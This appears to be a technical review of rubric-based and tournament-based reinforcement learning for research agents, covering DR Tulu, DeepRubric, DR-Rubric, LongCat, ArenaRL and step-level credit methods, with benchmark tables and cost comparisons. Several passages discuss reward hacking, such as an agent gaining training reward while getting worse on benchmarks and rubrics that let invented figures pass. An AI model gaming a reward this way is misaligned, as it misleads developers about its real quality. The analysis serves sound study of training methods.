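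People also wrote or checked the rubrics in the four benchmarks. HealthBench alone contains 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Shao and colleagues needed measurements from outside the training reward to decide when to restore the citation reward and when to stop training. Without measurements like these, developers would need human graders to notice that a run is going wrong.

### Model judges in training and in testing

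Model judges applying rubrics scored DR Tulu both in training and on the benchmarks, so some of the 11-point gain could come from habits that raise these scores but that readers don't like. ResearchQA uses GPT-4.1-mini, the same judge as in training, and HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, which wrote the added criteria. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, even when the criteria are objective.

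The results do not suggest that this family preference explains much of the gain. Between SFT and the end of RL, DR Tulu gained an average of 11.2 points on the two benchmarks with Google's judges and 11.0 on the two with OpenAI's. Shao and colleagues also repeated the first 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer. The average reached 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models filled those roles, so about three-quarters of the gain remained when the training judge came from a different family than the benchmarks' judges. DR Tulu was itself trained from Qwen3-8B, so the agent is unlikely to have simply absorbed a stronger judge's knowledge.

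Short factual questions are a more independent test because they have known answers. DR Tulu's average on three sets of such questions rose from 58.0 after SFT to 61.3 after RL, although RL had used only long-form questions. Most of the increase came from WebWalkerQA, which requires an agent to navigate websites, so RL seems to have improved the research as well as the writing. On ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79.6, even though DR Tulu's answers were less than a third as long.

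However, the agent that skipped SFT earned a higher training reward than the one that started with it but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues say reward hacking may be one cause. For example, when all eight reports are poor, the judge may reward superficial differences between them. The reward and the benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run, but a developer choosing between these two agents by training reward would have picked the worse one. Scale AI's later study of reward hacking examines how such gaps arise.

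*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested DR Tulu before and after RL on a different mix of research and reasoning tasks. Of six scores, three rose by at most two points, one stayed the same and two fell, by up to 4.3 points. Some of these tasks differ greatly from the long reports that RL was meant to improve, so a flat result is not surprising, but it suggests that the 11-point gain is specific to certain kinds of test. A more direct check would be to have people compare reports from before and after RL, as WebGPT's contractors compared its answers, but Shao and colleagues' main results include no such comparison.

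## DeepRubric: building the question and its rubric from the same evidence

For each of DR Tulu's rubrics, a model starts with an existing question and infers what a good report should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting with the question causes errors, because the question reveals little about what evidence exists. For example, nobody could tell from a request for a report on the German heat-pump market that some sales totals count shipments and others installations. If the rubric writer misses this, a report that confuses the two loses no points. The writer may also demand something that no source supports, such as every manufacturer's market share. A careful report then fails the criterion, while one that invents the shares may pass. Every attempt at a research task takes many searches and a long piece of writing, so a misleading reward wastes a lot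 of compute.

DeepRubric reverses the order. It first collects evidence on a topic, then writes both the question and the rubric from that evidence.

### From documents to a question

The process starts with a broad topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar's collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, splits the topic into up to six narrower questions, and a search program finds documents for each. The model drops any question that the documents can't answer and splits the others again, down to three levels below the topic. The resulting tree has about 55 questions on average, of which about 39 are leaves, the questions at the ends of the branches.

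The model then works back up the tree. It picks about five leaves that fit together, merges them in stages into one research question, and writes roughly seven criteria. A factual criterion names something the report should state and comes with supporting passages. A logical criterion checks a comparison or an inference. The rubric in this invented example has only three criteria.

| Leaf | What the documents show | Criterion | Weight |
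|---|---|---|---|
| How do sources count sales? | One total covers shipments, another installations | Factual: explains why the totals differ | 1.0 |
| Did subsidies affect demand? | Orders fell when a subsidy ended | Factual: reports the fall in orders | 0.6 |
| Are there enough installers? | Customers wait for months | Logical: weighs subsidies against the shortage of installers | 0.4 |

The model merges the first two leaves into "How much did subsidies change real demand?" It then adds the third to form the final question, "What has driven and held back heat-pump sales in Germany, and how reliable are the published figures?" This question covers everything in the rubric without giving away the answers.

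A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the program divides the score by 4. If a report gets 4, 2 and 1 on three criteria, its weighted average is 0.7. This average makes up 50% of the reward. Format and citations count for 20% each, and the number of tool calls, up to six, counts for 10%. If the same report gets full marks for format and 0.8 for citations, and the agent made three tool calls, the reward is 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.05, or 0.76.

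Before training, GPT-5.1 checked each question and rubric, using only evidence from the chosen leaves. It dropped 7.9% of the 9,838 pairs, leaving 9,064. It revised 91.5% of the original pairs and left 0.6% unchanged. In 56% of the revisions, the main problem was a mismatch between the question and rubric, so about half of all pairs had this problem even though both parts came from the same tree.

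### Training on 9,000 questions

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu also started from. They used 200 of the questions for SFT, with trajectories from GPT-5.1, and the rest for RL. RL ran for 140 steps, each with 64 questions and eight attempts per question, and took 750 GPU hours. The agent searched stored copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar during RL and the live web for the benchmarks.

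| Stage | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 40.6 |
| After SFT | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| After 75 RL steps | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| After 140 RL steps | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| Separate run: 18,000 questions, 280 steps | 86.3 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 69.4 |

Most of the improvement from RL came in the first 75 steps. Continuing to 285 steps on the same questions lowered the average slightly, to 68.1. The run with 18,000 questions also averaged 68.1 after 140 steps, but it reached 69.4 after 280. The extra questions helped only once the agent had gone through the first 9,000 or so, and some of this 1.3-point difference could be chance.

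The data cost $180 in model fees to generate, or about two cents for each question and its rubric. The whole project cost about $1,700, roughly the price of one ResearchRubrics prompt and rubric if experts earn $60 an hour.

### How much the tree contributes

To measure the tree's effect, Zhu and colleagues kept the same questions, had a model write new rubrics without the tree, and trained for 75 steps.

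| Source of the rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tree, with GPT-5.1's check | 67.1 |
| Tree, with DeepSeek-V3.2's check | 67.0 |
| Tree, unchecked | 65.6 |
| Question alone | 64.8 |
| Question and a search | 63.3 |

Rubrics written from the question alone raised the SFT model's score by 4.0 points, compared with 6.3 for the full method. Of the remaining 2.3 points, the unchecked tree added 0.8 and checking it added 1.5. These results only weakly support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the tree provides most of the benefit. The comparison may also favour the tree, because the model wrote every question to fit a tree. The check does not require a leading model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well as GPT-5.1.

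Searching made the rubrics slightly worse here but slightly better in DR Tulu's test. A search based on a broad question may return passages about side issues, which then become criteria, but neither experiment tests this.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly. They took 750 of the agent's reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name, a date or a "not". With the tree's rubrics, the judge scored the original higher in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% with search-based rubrics. But the agent had trained on the tree's rubrics, so its reports may have tended to include the facts those rubrics check. The test also doesn't show whether the criteria cover what matters most to a reader.

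In a blind comparison, three people with research experience judged 30 pairs of reports from DeepRubric and DR Tulu. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's report in 12 pairs and DR Tulu's in 8, and called 10 a tie. On factual support, they preferred DeepRubric's by 15 to 7. Zhu and colleagues treat the sample as too small to measure the size of any advantage.

### Comparing the cost with DR Tulu's

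The two agents share a base model but trained under very different conditions. DR Tulu ran on H100 chips, which are faster than DeepRubric's A100s, but limits on its live search services left them idle for some of the time. *RubricEM* (2026), on another research agent trained with rubrics, describes cutting from 32 chips to 16 for the same reason. DR Tulu also had 80 times as many SFT trajectories. Its published average includes HealthBench, which Zhu and colleagues left out, so the table uses only the three benchmarks both teams reported.

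| | DeepRubric | DR Tulu at 1,900 steps | DR Tulu, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL attempts | 71,680 | 486,400 | 1,024,000 |
| GPU hours of RL | 750 | 9,700 | 27,000 |
| Average score | 68.3 | 68.2 | 69.8 |

Zhu and colleagues' headline claim of 13 times fewer GPU hours is a comparison with the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu. DeepRubric needed 6.8 times fewer attempts to reach the same score, and each attempt took about half as many GPU hours. The number of attempts is the better measure of the training data because it doesn't depend on the chips or search delays. Compared with DR Tulu's final version, DeepRubric used 36 times fewer GPU hours but scored 1.5 points lower. The run with 18,000 questions reduced that gap to 0.4 points.

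DeepRubric and DR Tulu scored almost the same in an outside test. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on rewarding single steps of a research task, gave both agents the same search tools and reports averages of 55.2 for DeepRubric and 55.5 for DR Tulu. One of its four benchmarks consists of DeepRubric's own questions. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu leads by 1.1 points, mostly because of ResearchRubrics, where people wrote the criteria. The same paper shows that DeepRubric's data is useful to other developers, since ordinary GRPO on 7,149 of its questions raised another Qwen3-8B agent's average from 52.4 to 58.2.

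### DR-Rubric: research before the rubric

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* proposes DR-Rubric, which keeps existing questions but researches each one more thoroughly before writing criteria. A research agent runs up to ten rounds of searches. It is instructed to collect the facts a good answer needs, points of disagreement and mistakes that models are likely to make, without answering the question itself. A model then turns these notes into yes-or-no criteria with equal weights. For a question about efficient attention methods in language models, one criterion might require at least two methods, and another might forbid a common false claim about their speed.

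The team trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from existing research, science, medical and writing collections. One round of RL took about 20,000 attempts, with five passes over the questions and four attempts at each question per pass. The team repeated the training with different rubric writers. In the last version, the model being trained wrote its own rubrics and wrote them again after each of three rounds.

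| Rubric writer | Average on three research tests | Average on three multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Rubrics supplied with the questions | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The model itself, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The model itself, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The gains on research tasks depend heavily on who writes the rubrics. GPT-5's rubrics raised the average by 2.9 points, while the model's own rubrics raised it by only 0.3 in the first round and 1.0 after three. On multiple-choice questions, the model's own rubrics worked best. On research tasks, GPT-5's rubrics were barely better than those supplied with the questions, some of which physicians had written. That is still a good result for a developer who has no such rubrics. But the comparison doesn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so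 we can't tell how much the searching helped.

The paper presents the small number of questions as evidence of efficiency, since DR Tulu used 25,000 examples and scored lower on the same tests. But on ResearchQA, DR-Rubric's starting model scored 69.9 before any RL, already ahead of DR Tulu's 67.1. Much of the lead on ResearchQA may come from using the search tool and format that the starting model was trained with, rather than from better rubrics.

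Models can't keep improving indefinitely by training on their own rubrics. When the team kept training a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on research tasks fell from about 51 after the third round to 22.7 after the fourth, and training broke down in the fifth. One round before the drop, the share of rewards at or near the minimum or maximum had jumped from 5% to 20%, which suggests that the rubrics no longer separated good answers from mediocre ones. The team recommends stopping when this share passes 15% or doubles, whichever is higher.

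### Training data for LongCat-DeepResearch

Large developers now use similar methods. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a research system whose training data follows principles from DeepRubric and QUEST. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model write 8,000 research tasks, each with a tree of criteria.

In Meituan's pipeline, a model writes a question and its rubric from either a review article or a set of excerpts from several sources. For rubrics based on an article, a program then searches the web for each required fact, excluding the original article. If other pages don't fully support a fact, the pipeline revises or drops the criterion. This prevents the rubric from requiring something that only one hidden document contains. The pipeline also checks for questions that reveal their own answers.

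A "teacher" version of the system then works on each question. Several planning agents explore the topic and agree on an outline, other agents research and write one section each, and editors remove repetition and resolve conflicts. Meituan records every stage, so one report yields separate trajectories for planning, research and editing. It uses these trajectories to train its general-purpose models.

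| Test | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.3 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.4 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.8 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Meituan's own test | 76.0 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 42.5 |

The other columns show the companies' deep research products, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best agents in the original ResearchRubrics study, from 2025, scored below 68%. On DeepResearch Bench, a score of 50 means a report is as good as a reference report Gemini wrote in April 2025, so the leading products are only moderately better by this measure. LongCat's reports did worse on readability than ChatGPT's and Claude's, and Meituan acknowledges that they can be long, dense or repetitive.

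The scores don't show how much the training data contributed. With the previous LongCat model, replacing a single agent with the planners, researchers and editors raised the average on the three public tests from 47.0 to 58.1. Switching to the current model then raised it to 62.1. The new research data can account for at most part of this increase, because the model also trained on other material.

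### What questions built from documents leave out

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions reflect the documents' contents rather than what people ask. Their copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2018, and their two document collections offer little for legal work or a company's private research. Xie and colleagues chose topics from Google Trends, which keeps the subjects current, but a model still writes the requests, which tend to be clearer than those from real users.

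DeepRubric's instructions require each question to be self-contained and have an answerable scope. A homeowner is more likely to ask "Is a heat pump worth it?" without mentioning the age of the house, the climate or the budget. A good agent might ask for these details or give separate answers for different houses, but training only on complete questions gives it little practice at either. The tree also drops questions that the documents can't answer, so the agent may rarely need to report that no reliable figure exists.

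When a broad question is written from specific evidence, an agent can also lose points for following a different but equally sensible line of research. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test for research agents, for example, has one criterion for each documented link between two subjects, but its request mentions only the broader theme, which keeps the agent from simply working through a list.

LongCat lost points in a similar way on DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from expert articles. One task was to review research on generative AI and jobs up to June 2023. LongCat's report was 121,000 characters long and scored 11 out of 100. It missed several studies, including one on scientific writing and one comparing chatbots' answers to patients with physicians' answers. The rubric required both, but another expert might have left them out. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026)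 compared 3,079 Chinese financial reports and found that a single report covers only about half of the analytical questions typical of its kind. Taking the criteria from a different report changed the agents' scores and their ranking. DeepRubric should reduce this problem by using several documents, though it still keeps only about five of a tree's 39 leaves.

Documents help least with matters of taste. A travel guide can supply prices and opening hours, but not whether a particular family would prefer museums or a beach. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test built from everyday tasks, experts wrote mostly objective criteria and made any unavoidable preference criteria optional. For recommendations, the rubrics reward comparing the options and respecting the user's constraints, so different choices can all earn full marks. This is fair to the agent, but when two plans are both sound, it provides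 no training signal for choosing the one the family would enjoy much more.

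## ArenaRL: ranking trajectories instead of scoring them

A judge that reads two travel plans side by side can pick the better one even when both earn full marks under a rubric, as WebGPT's labellers did with answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 paper from a team at Alibaba, bases RL for agents on this kind of comparison. A language model judges a knockout tournament between an agent's attempts at one task, and each attempt's reward depends on where it finishes.

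### When the judge's noise becomes the signal

Zhang and colleagues designed the tournament to solve a problem they call discriminative collapse. As an agent improves, its attempts become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives nearly all of them between, say, 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's scores for the same attempt also vary a little between readings. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies this noise along with the real differences.

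In this invented example, a judge scores four travel plans. The second column shows each plan's average score over many readings, and the fourth shows its score on one reading.

| Plan | Average score | Advantage it should get | Score on one reading | Advantage it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | +1.34 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.87 | +0.65 |
| C | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.88 | +1.03 |
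| D | 0.82 | −1.34 | 0.81 | −1.59 |

The errors on the single reading are between 0.01 and 0.04, about as large as the real differences, so training pushes the model most strongly towards the third-best plan and slightly away from the best one. If the average scores had been 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the same errors would have left the order unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with one query from their training. When the judge scored the same group of attempts repeatedly, the scores for a single attempt varied about as much as the scores of different attempts. One query doesn't show how common this is, but other developers have also had trouble with bunched scores. When Xie and colleagues used a judge to score research reports for QUEST, about half of the scores were close to the maximum. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tested a model that was learning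 to write both answers and rubrics. In 27–32% of groups, every attempt got exactly the same reward, and the share rose to 44% late in training.

An exact tie only wastes compute, but a near-tie can do more harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measured this in groups where every attempt had failed and the rewards differed only by a tiny bonus for predictability. Dividing by the standard deviation produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division, and the agents drifted towards familiar situations instead of solving the task. The same division would amplify small differences in a judge's scores. *Thomson* (2026), on training large models, describes how to detect the problem before using a judge in training, by having it score the same answers several times and comparing that variation with the differences between answers.

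### Comparing two attempts

ArenaRL's judge receives the user's request and two trajectories, each with the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. It scores both on the same rubric, giving up to 10 points per criterion. For travel plans, three criteria cover the steps the agent took (breadth, relevance and detail) and make up 60% of the total. Four cover the answer (relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity) and make up 40%. For research reports, the steps and the answer count equally.

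Language models that compare two texts often favour the one in a particular position, such as the first. The judge therefore reads each pair twice, with the order swapped, and ArenaRL adds up the two scores for each attempt:

s_A = (score of A when shown first) + (score of A when shown second)

Suppose plan A deserves 7.0 and plan B deserves 7.2, but the judge gives an extra 0.5 to whichever comes first. With A first, A wins by 7.5 to 7.2. With B first, B wins by 7.7 to 7.0. Across both orders, A totals 14.5 and B totals 14.9, so the better plan wins. This works only if the bonus is about the same size in both readings. A preference for long plans doesn't depend on the order, so swapping doesn't remove it.

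The judge still produces scores, but ArenaRL uses them mainly to decide which plan wins. The judge reads both plans together, so if it is unusually strict, both lose points and the winner stays the same. When the judge scores each plan separately, it may be strict with one and lenient with another.

### The seeded knockout

A round robin compares every attempt with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N attempts, or 28 for eight attempts and 120 for 16. A knockout needs only N − 1, because each comparison eliminates one attempt. But if the two best attempts meet in the first round, the loser gets a poor rank.

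ArenaRL reduces this risk by seeding the attempts, as tennis tournaments do with players. For eight attempts, it works as follows:

1. The agent makes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next token. This attempt, the anchor, serves as a reference. The agent makes the other seven with some randomness, so that they differ.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor. The scores from these comparisons determine the seeds from 1 to 8. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven comparisons.
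3. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5. Seeds 1 and 2 can meet only in the final.
4. Attempts that survive longer rank higher. Those that go out in the same round are ranked by their scores from all their comparisons so far.

For a group of eight trajectories, the seeding takes seven comparisons and the knockout takes another seven (4 + 2 + 1). The total of 14 matches the paper's formula, 2N − 2, and is half of what a round robin needs. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so the tournament takes 28 readings instead of 56. At least one comparison is a repeat, because the anchor and its first knockout opponent were already compared during the seeding.

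ArenaRL then turns the ranks into rewards, with rank 0 for the winner:

r = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

With eight attempts, the rewards run from 1 for the winner down to 0 in steps of 1/7. GRPO's usual formula turns these into advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, -0.22, -0.65, -1.09 and -1.53. With four attempts, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the judge had ranked the four travel plans correctly, the plans would have received the advantages in the table's third column.

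Zhang and colleagues tried four other ways of ranking the attempts. They used each one to train a model on travel planning, with groups of eight attempts, and tested the trained model on 250 tasks. The model scored 16.4% before RL.

| Method | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt against the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
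| Double elimination (out after two losses) | About 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

All five methods improved the model considerably, even the simple comparison with the anchor. The differences between them are less certain, because a win rate based on 250 tasks has a sampling error of about three points. The seeded knockout may be no better than double elimination, which started from a random draw, but nothing suggests that the additional comparisons in a round robin are worth making. Making more attempts helped more. With the seeded knockout, the win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16.

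### Travel plans and research reports

The travel tasks come from Open-Travel, one of two task collections that Zhang and colleagues built, partly from real user queries. The tasks are all in Chinese. In each one, the agent has to plan a route with several stops, plan a day in one city, compare transport options, find places nearby, or plan a trip of several days. It can search for places, get directions from Alibaba's map service, search the web, and look up flights and trains. A language model invents the flights and trains, with plausible times and prices, so a plan that meets its budget in the test may not be bookable.

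Open-DeepResearch has 100 test tasks in Chinese and English, such as writing a technical report, outlining a research plan or explaining a complex idea. Together, the two collections also provide 5,262 SFT trajectories from strong closed models and 3,842 RL requests.

In both tests, two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, compare the agent's attempt with a reference attempt by a strong closed model. The score is the share of comparisons the agent wins, excluding ties. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT, then with ArenaRL, GRPO or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model based on whole responses instead of single tokens. All three methods used the same judge in training, but for GRPO and GSPO it scored each answer separately.

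| | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Research tasks with a usable report | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.6% | 19.1% | 89% | 76.7 |

The research scores count only tasks on which the agent delivered a report. Most of the other attempts ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. GRPO's 25.2% is therefore based on 17 reports. If missing reports counted as losses, GRPO would score about 4% and ArenaRL about 64%. But a judge can also penalize missing reports without a tournament, by giving them a zero. The fall from 32% to 17% under GRPO suggests that this baseline had problems besides noisy scores.

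The writing tests favor ArenaRL's method less because they come from three public benchmarks where a judge scores each text separately instead of comparing texts, as ArenaRL does in training. ArenaRL scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO, though it did slightly worse than GSPO on answering open questions. Separate scores work better here than in training because a benchmark averages them over many texts, which cancels out much of the noise.

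### How much the comparisons contribute

ArenaRL's judge evaluated the agent's steps as well as its answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO received only the answer. Three of the seven test criteria for research reports concern the steps, so ArenaRL was trained on criteria that the other methods were not trained on. But ArenaRL also averaged 57.9% on the four criteria that concern the answer, compared with 21.3% for GRPO, so the difference in training criteria doesn't explain its whole lead.

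*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, separates the two effects better. It also tests Pref-GRPO, an existing method that compares all pairs of attempts, with a judge that sees only the answers. The two papers report identical results for SFT, GRPO and GSPO, so the conditions appear to be the same.

| What the judge did in training | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch |
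|---|---|---|
| Scored answers (GRPO) | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Compared answers (Pref-GRPO) | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| Compared whole trajectories (ArenaRL) | 41.8% | 64.3% |

Comparing answers instead of scoring them roughly doubled the win rates on both travel and research tasks. The rest of ArenaRL's lead, 10 points on travel and 17 on research, may come mostly from letting the judge see the agent's steps.

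Qwen3-Max was both the judge in training and one of the two judges in the tests. To address the concern about overfitting, Zhang and colleagues ran a human evaluation, in which people agreed with the model judges in 73.9% of cases. That is close to the 73% agreement between WebGPT's labellers. The test judges are therefore reasonably good at picking the better attempt, but people could still disagree with them about the size of ArenaRL's lead, especially if the judges' errors favour one kind of plan. The method in *ArenaFlow* uses the same tournament, and it scored slightly higher on Open-Travel with GPT-5 (56.8%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.6%) as the training judge than with Qwen3-Max (55.4%). The gains therefore do not depend on using the same judge in training and testing.

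Alibaba also tried ArenaRL on data from Amap, its map service. On open-ended requests, such as finding a quiet bar with a river view open after 10 pm, the "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80%. For ordinary place searches, the paper reports a "75% to 83% gain in search accuracy". This probably means a rise from 75% to 83%, as a summary of Amap Tech's *How ArenaRL Enables Open‑World Travel Agents to Learn via Comparative Reinforcement Learning* puts it. Zhang and colleagues do not define the business metric or compare ArenaRL with GRPO on this data, so the figures show that the trained model was useful but not that the tournament was responsible.

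### A test by another team

The best outside test is *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), by Yang, Chen and colleagues at Renmin University and the social media company Xiaohongshu. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on DR Tulu's RL questions, with eight attempts per question, and changed only how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. Each knockout tournament started from a random draw, without seeding. They repeated the tournaments up to eight times and added up the wins. The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench after one and two passes through the questions.

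| Reward | Comparisons per question | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score (GRPO) | None | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion (GRPO) | None | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion (GDPO) | None | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
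| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

These results mostly support ArenaRL. GRPO with overall scores made the model worse on the second pass, while nearly all the methods that compare trajectories kept improving it. After one pass, however, a single random knockout did no better than GRPO with a score for each criterion, which fits Zhang and colleagues' warning about unlucky draws. Two random knockouts need 14 comparisons, as many as ArenaRL's seeded knockout, but this study did not test seeding.

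GDPO's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that separate scores are the problem. GDPO standardizes the scores on each criterion before adding them, so the other criteria don't outweigh one on which attempts differ only slightly. After two passes, it performed as well as comparing all pairs, with no pairwise comparisons. At least part of the collapse may therefore come from how developers combine the scores.

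The scores are also unstable. The three-knockout setting was best after one pass but among the weaker settings after two, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. Qwen2.5-72B judged the reports both in training and on the benchmark, which could favour any method that learned its preferences well.

### What a rank leaves out

A tournament always has a winner, even if every attempt is bad. If all eight travel plans exceed the budget, the best of them still gets an advantage of +1.53, and training reinforces the overspending along with whatever made that plan better. GRPO has a similar weakness because its advantages are also relative. But with separate scores, a developer can see that the average is low, or keep only attempts above a fixed score for SFT. Ranks always give an average reward of 0.5, however good or bad the agent has become. Yang and colleagues therefore judged progress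 by outside tests instead of the reward curve.

For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem by running the tests first and separating the attempts that pass from those that fail. A judge then compares attempts only within each group, favoring cleaner work among the passing attempts and more progress among the failed ones, so a failed attempt can't outrank a passing one. A travel planner could do something similar for the parts of a plan that a program can check, such as the budget and opening hours.

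Ranking also creates differences where none exist. Eight equally good plans ought to produce no update, as they would if they received identical scores. A tournament gives the plan ranked first an advantage of +1.53 and the plan ranked last −1.53, even though their order is more or less due to chance. Ranking removes noise only if the judge can tell the attempts apart when it compares them directly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* points out that similar rewards may reflect either a poor rubric or attempts that are alike, and a tournament helps only when the rubric is the problem.

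Comparisons also depend on a suitable opponent. After their agent's scores bunched near the maximum, Xie and colleagues compared each of its reports with one by a stronger teacher. The agent lost almost every time, so its rewards fell towards zero. ArenaRL compares attempts by the same agent, which makes the contests closer but leaves the judge without a much better plan for comparison.

The judge's own preferences still affect a ranking. Zhang and colleagues mention a preference for length as one source of error in separate scores, but a judge can just as easily prefer the longer of two plans. A small, consistent preference may matter even more in a tournament. If it decides close contests, the longer plan wins round after round and gets the full reward, even though its separate scores would have been only slightly higher. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing attempts doesn't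 remove the judge's errors.

### The cost of reading everything several times

A tournament raises V, the cost of checking an attempt in the cost formula. ArenaRL makes 14 comparisons among eight attempts, so each attempt appears in 3.5 comparisons on average. The judge makes each comparison in both orders, so it reads each attempt seven times on average instead of once. For long research trajectories, Zhang and colleagues reduced the group from 16 attempts to eight and the number of tasks per step from eight to four.

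*ArenaFlow* reports the cost for 16 attempts at each of eight travel tasks, which corresponds to one training step.

| | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 minutes |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 minutes |
| All pairs, answers only | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 minutes |

ArenaRL used five times as many judge tokens as GRPO, partly because each call covers two plans and the steps that led to them. But a training step took only a third longer, since the agent's attempts take up much of the time. The table lists 240 judge calls, which equals the number of comparisons (30 for each of eight tasks), so it apparently doesn't count the second reading of each pair, with the order swapped.

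The delay was much greater for Yang and colleagues, who ran their judge on their own hardware. Training took an average of 11.5 hours with separate scores, 59.7 hours with one knockout and 88.6 hours with all pairs. One knockout needs seven judge calls per question and scoring needs eight, so the number of calls can't explain why the knockout was slower. Each knockout call covers two long reports, and each round has to wait for the previous one.

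*Reasoning Arena* (2026), which uses tournaments when a program gives every attempt in a group the same verdict, shortens the wait by starting comparisons before all the attempts are complete. As soon as an attempt finishes, the judge compares it with three that finished earlier. Counting wins would be unfair because some attempts would meet weaker opponents, so the method estimates each attempt's strength with a Bradley-Terry model. This model uses the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* reduces the work of handling order bias by having the judge read each pair only once, in random order. This doesn't cancel the bias within each pair, but it keeps the judge from consistently favouring the same attempts.

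All of these methods still reduce a long trajectory to one number, so training reinforces a winner's mistakes along with its good steps. *ArenaFlow* describes this as a limit of ArenaRL. In ArenaFlow, the judge also identifies the steps that decided each comparison, and those steps get extra credit if the attempt ranks above average. The judge also extracts general advice that the agent can use on later tasks. Without SFT, ArenaFlow reached a win rate of 55.4% on Open-Travel, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL. Removing the extra credit lowered the win rate to 48.6%, and removing the stored advice lowered it to 41.2%, so the advice seems to have contributed more.

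## Dr.Credit: rewarding single steps of a long research task

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the fourth of twelve research steps opens the page that explains why the heat-pump sales totals differ, and most of the others find nothing useful. Training reinforces all twelve steps if the report is good and discourages all twelve, including the fourth, if it is poor. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The errors cancel out over many attempts, since useless searches also appear in bad attempts, but running that many research attempts is expensive.

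ArenaFlow's extra credit for decisive steps is one remedy. Other methods give each step a reward of its own.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

This is fairly easy when the task has a known answer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, calculate how likely the model is to produce the correct answer after each turn (one round of reasoning, a tool call and its output). The turn's reward is the increase:

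r_t = log p(answer after turn t) − log p(answer after turn t − 1)

For longer answers, the log probability is an average over the answer's tokens. If a search raises the probability of a one-token answer from 5% to 20%, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. An irrelevant search gets a reward of about zero, and a misleading one gets a negative reward. The calculation needs no judge and lengthened each training step by less than 0.02%.

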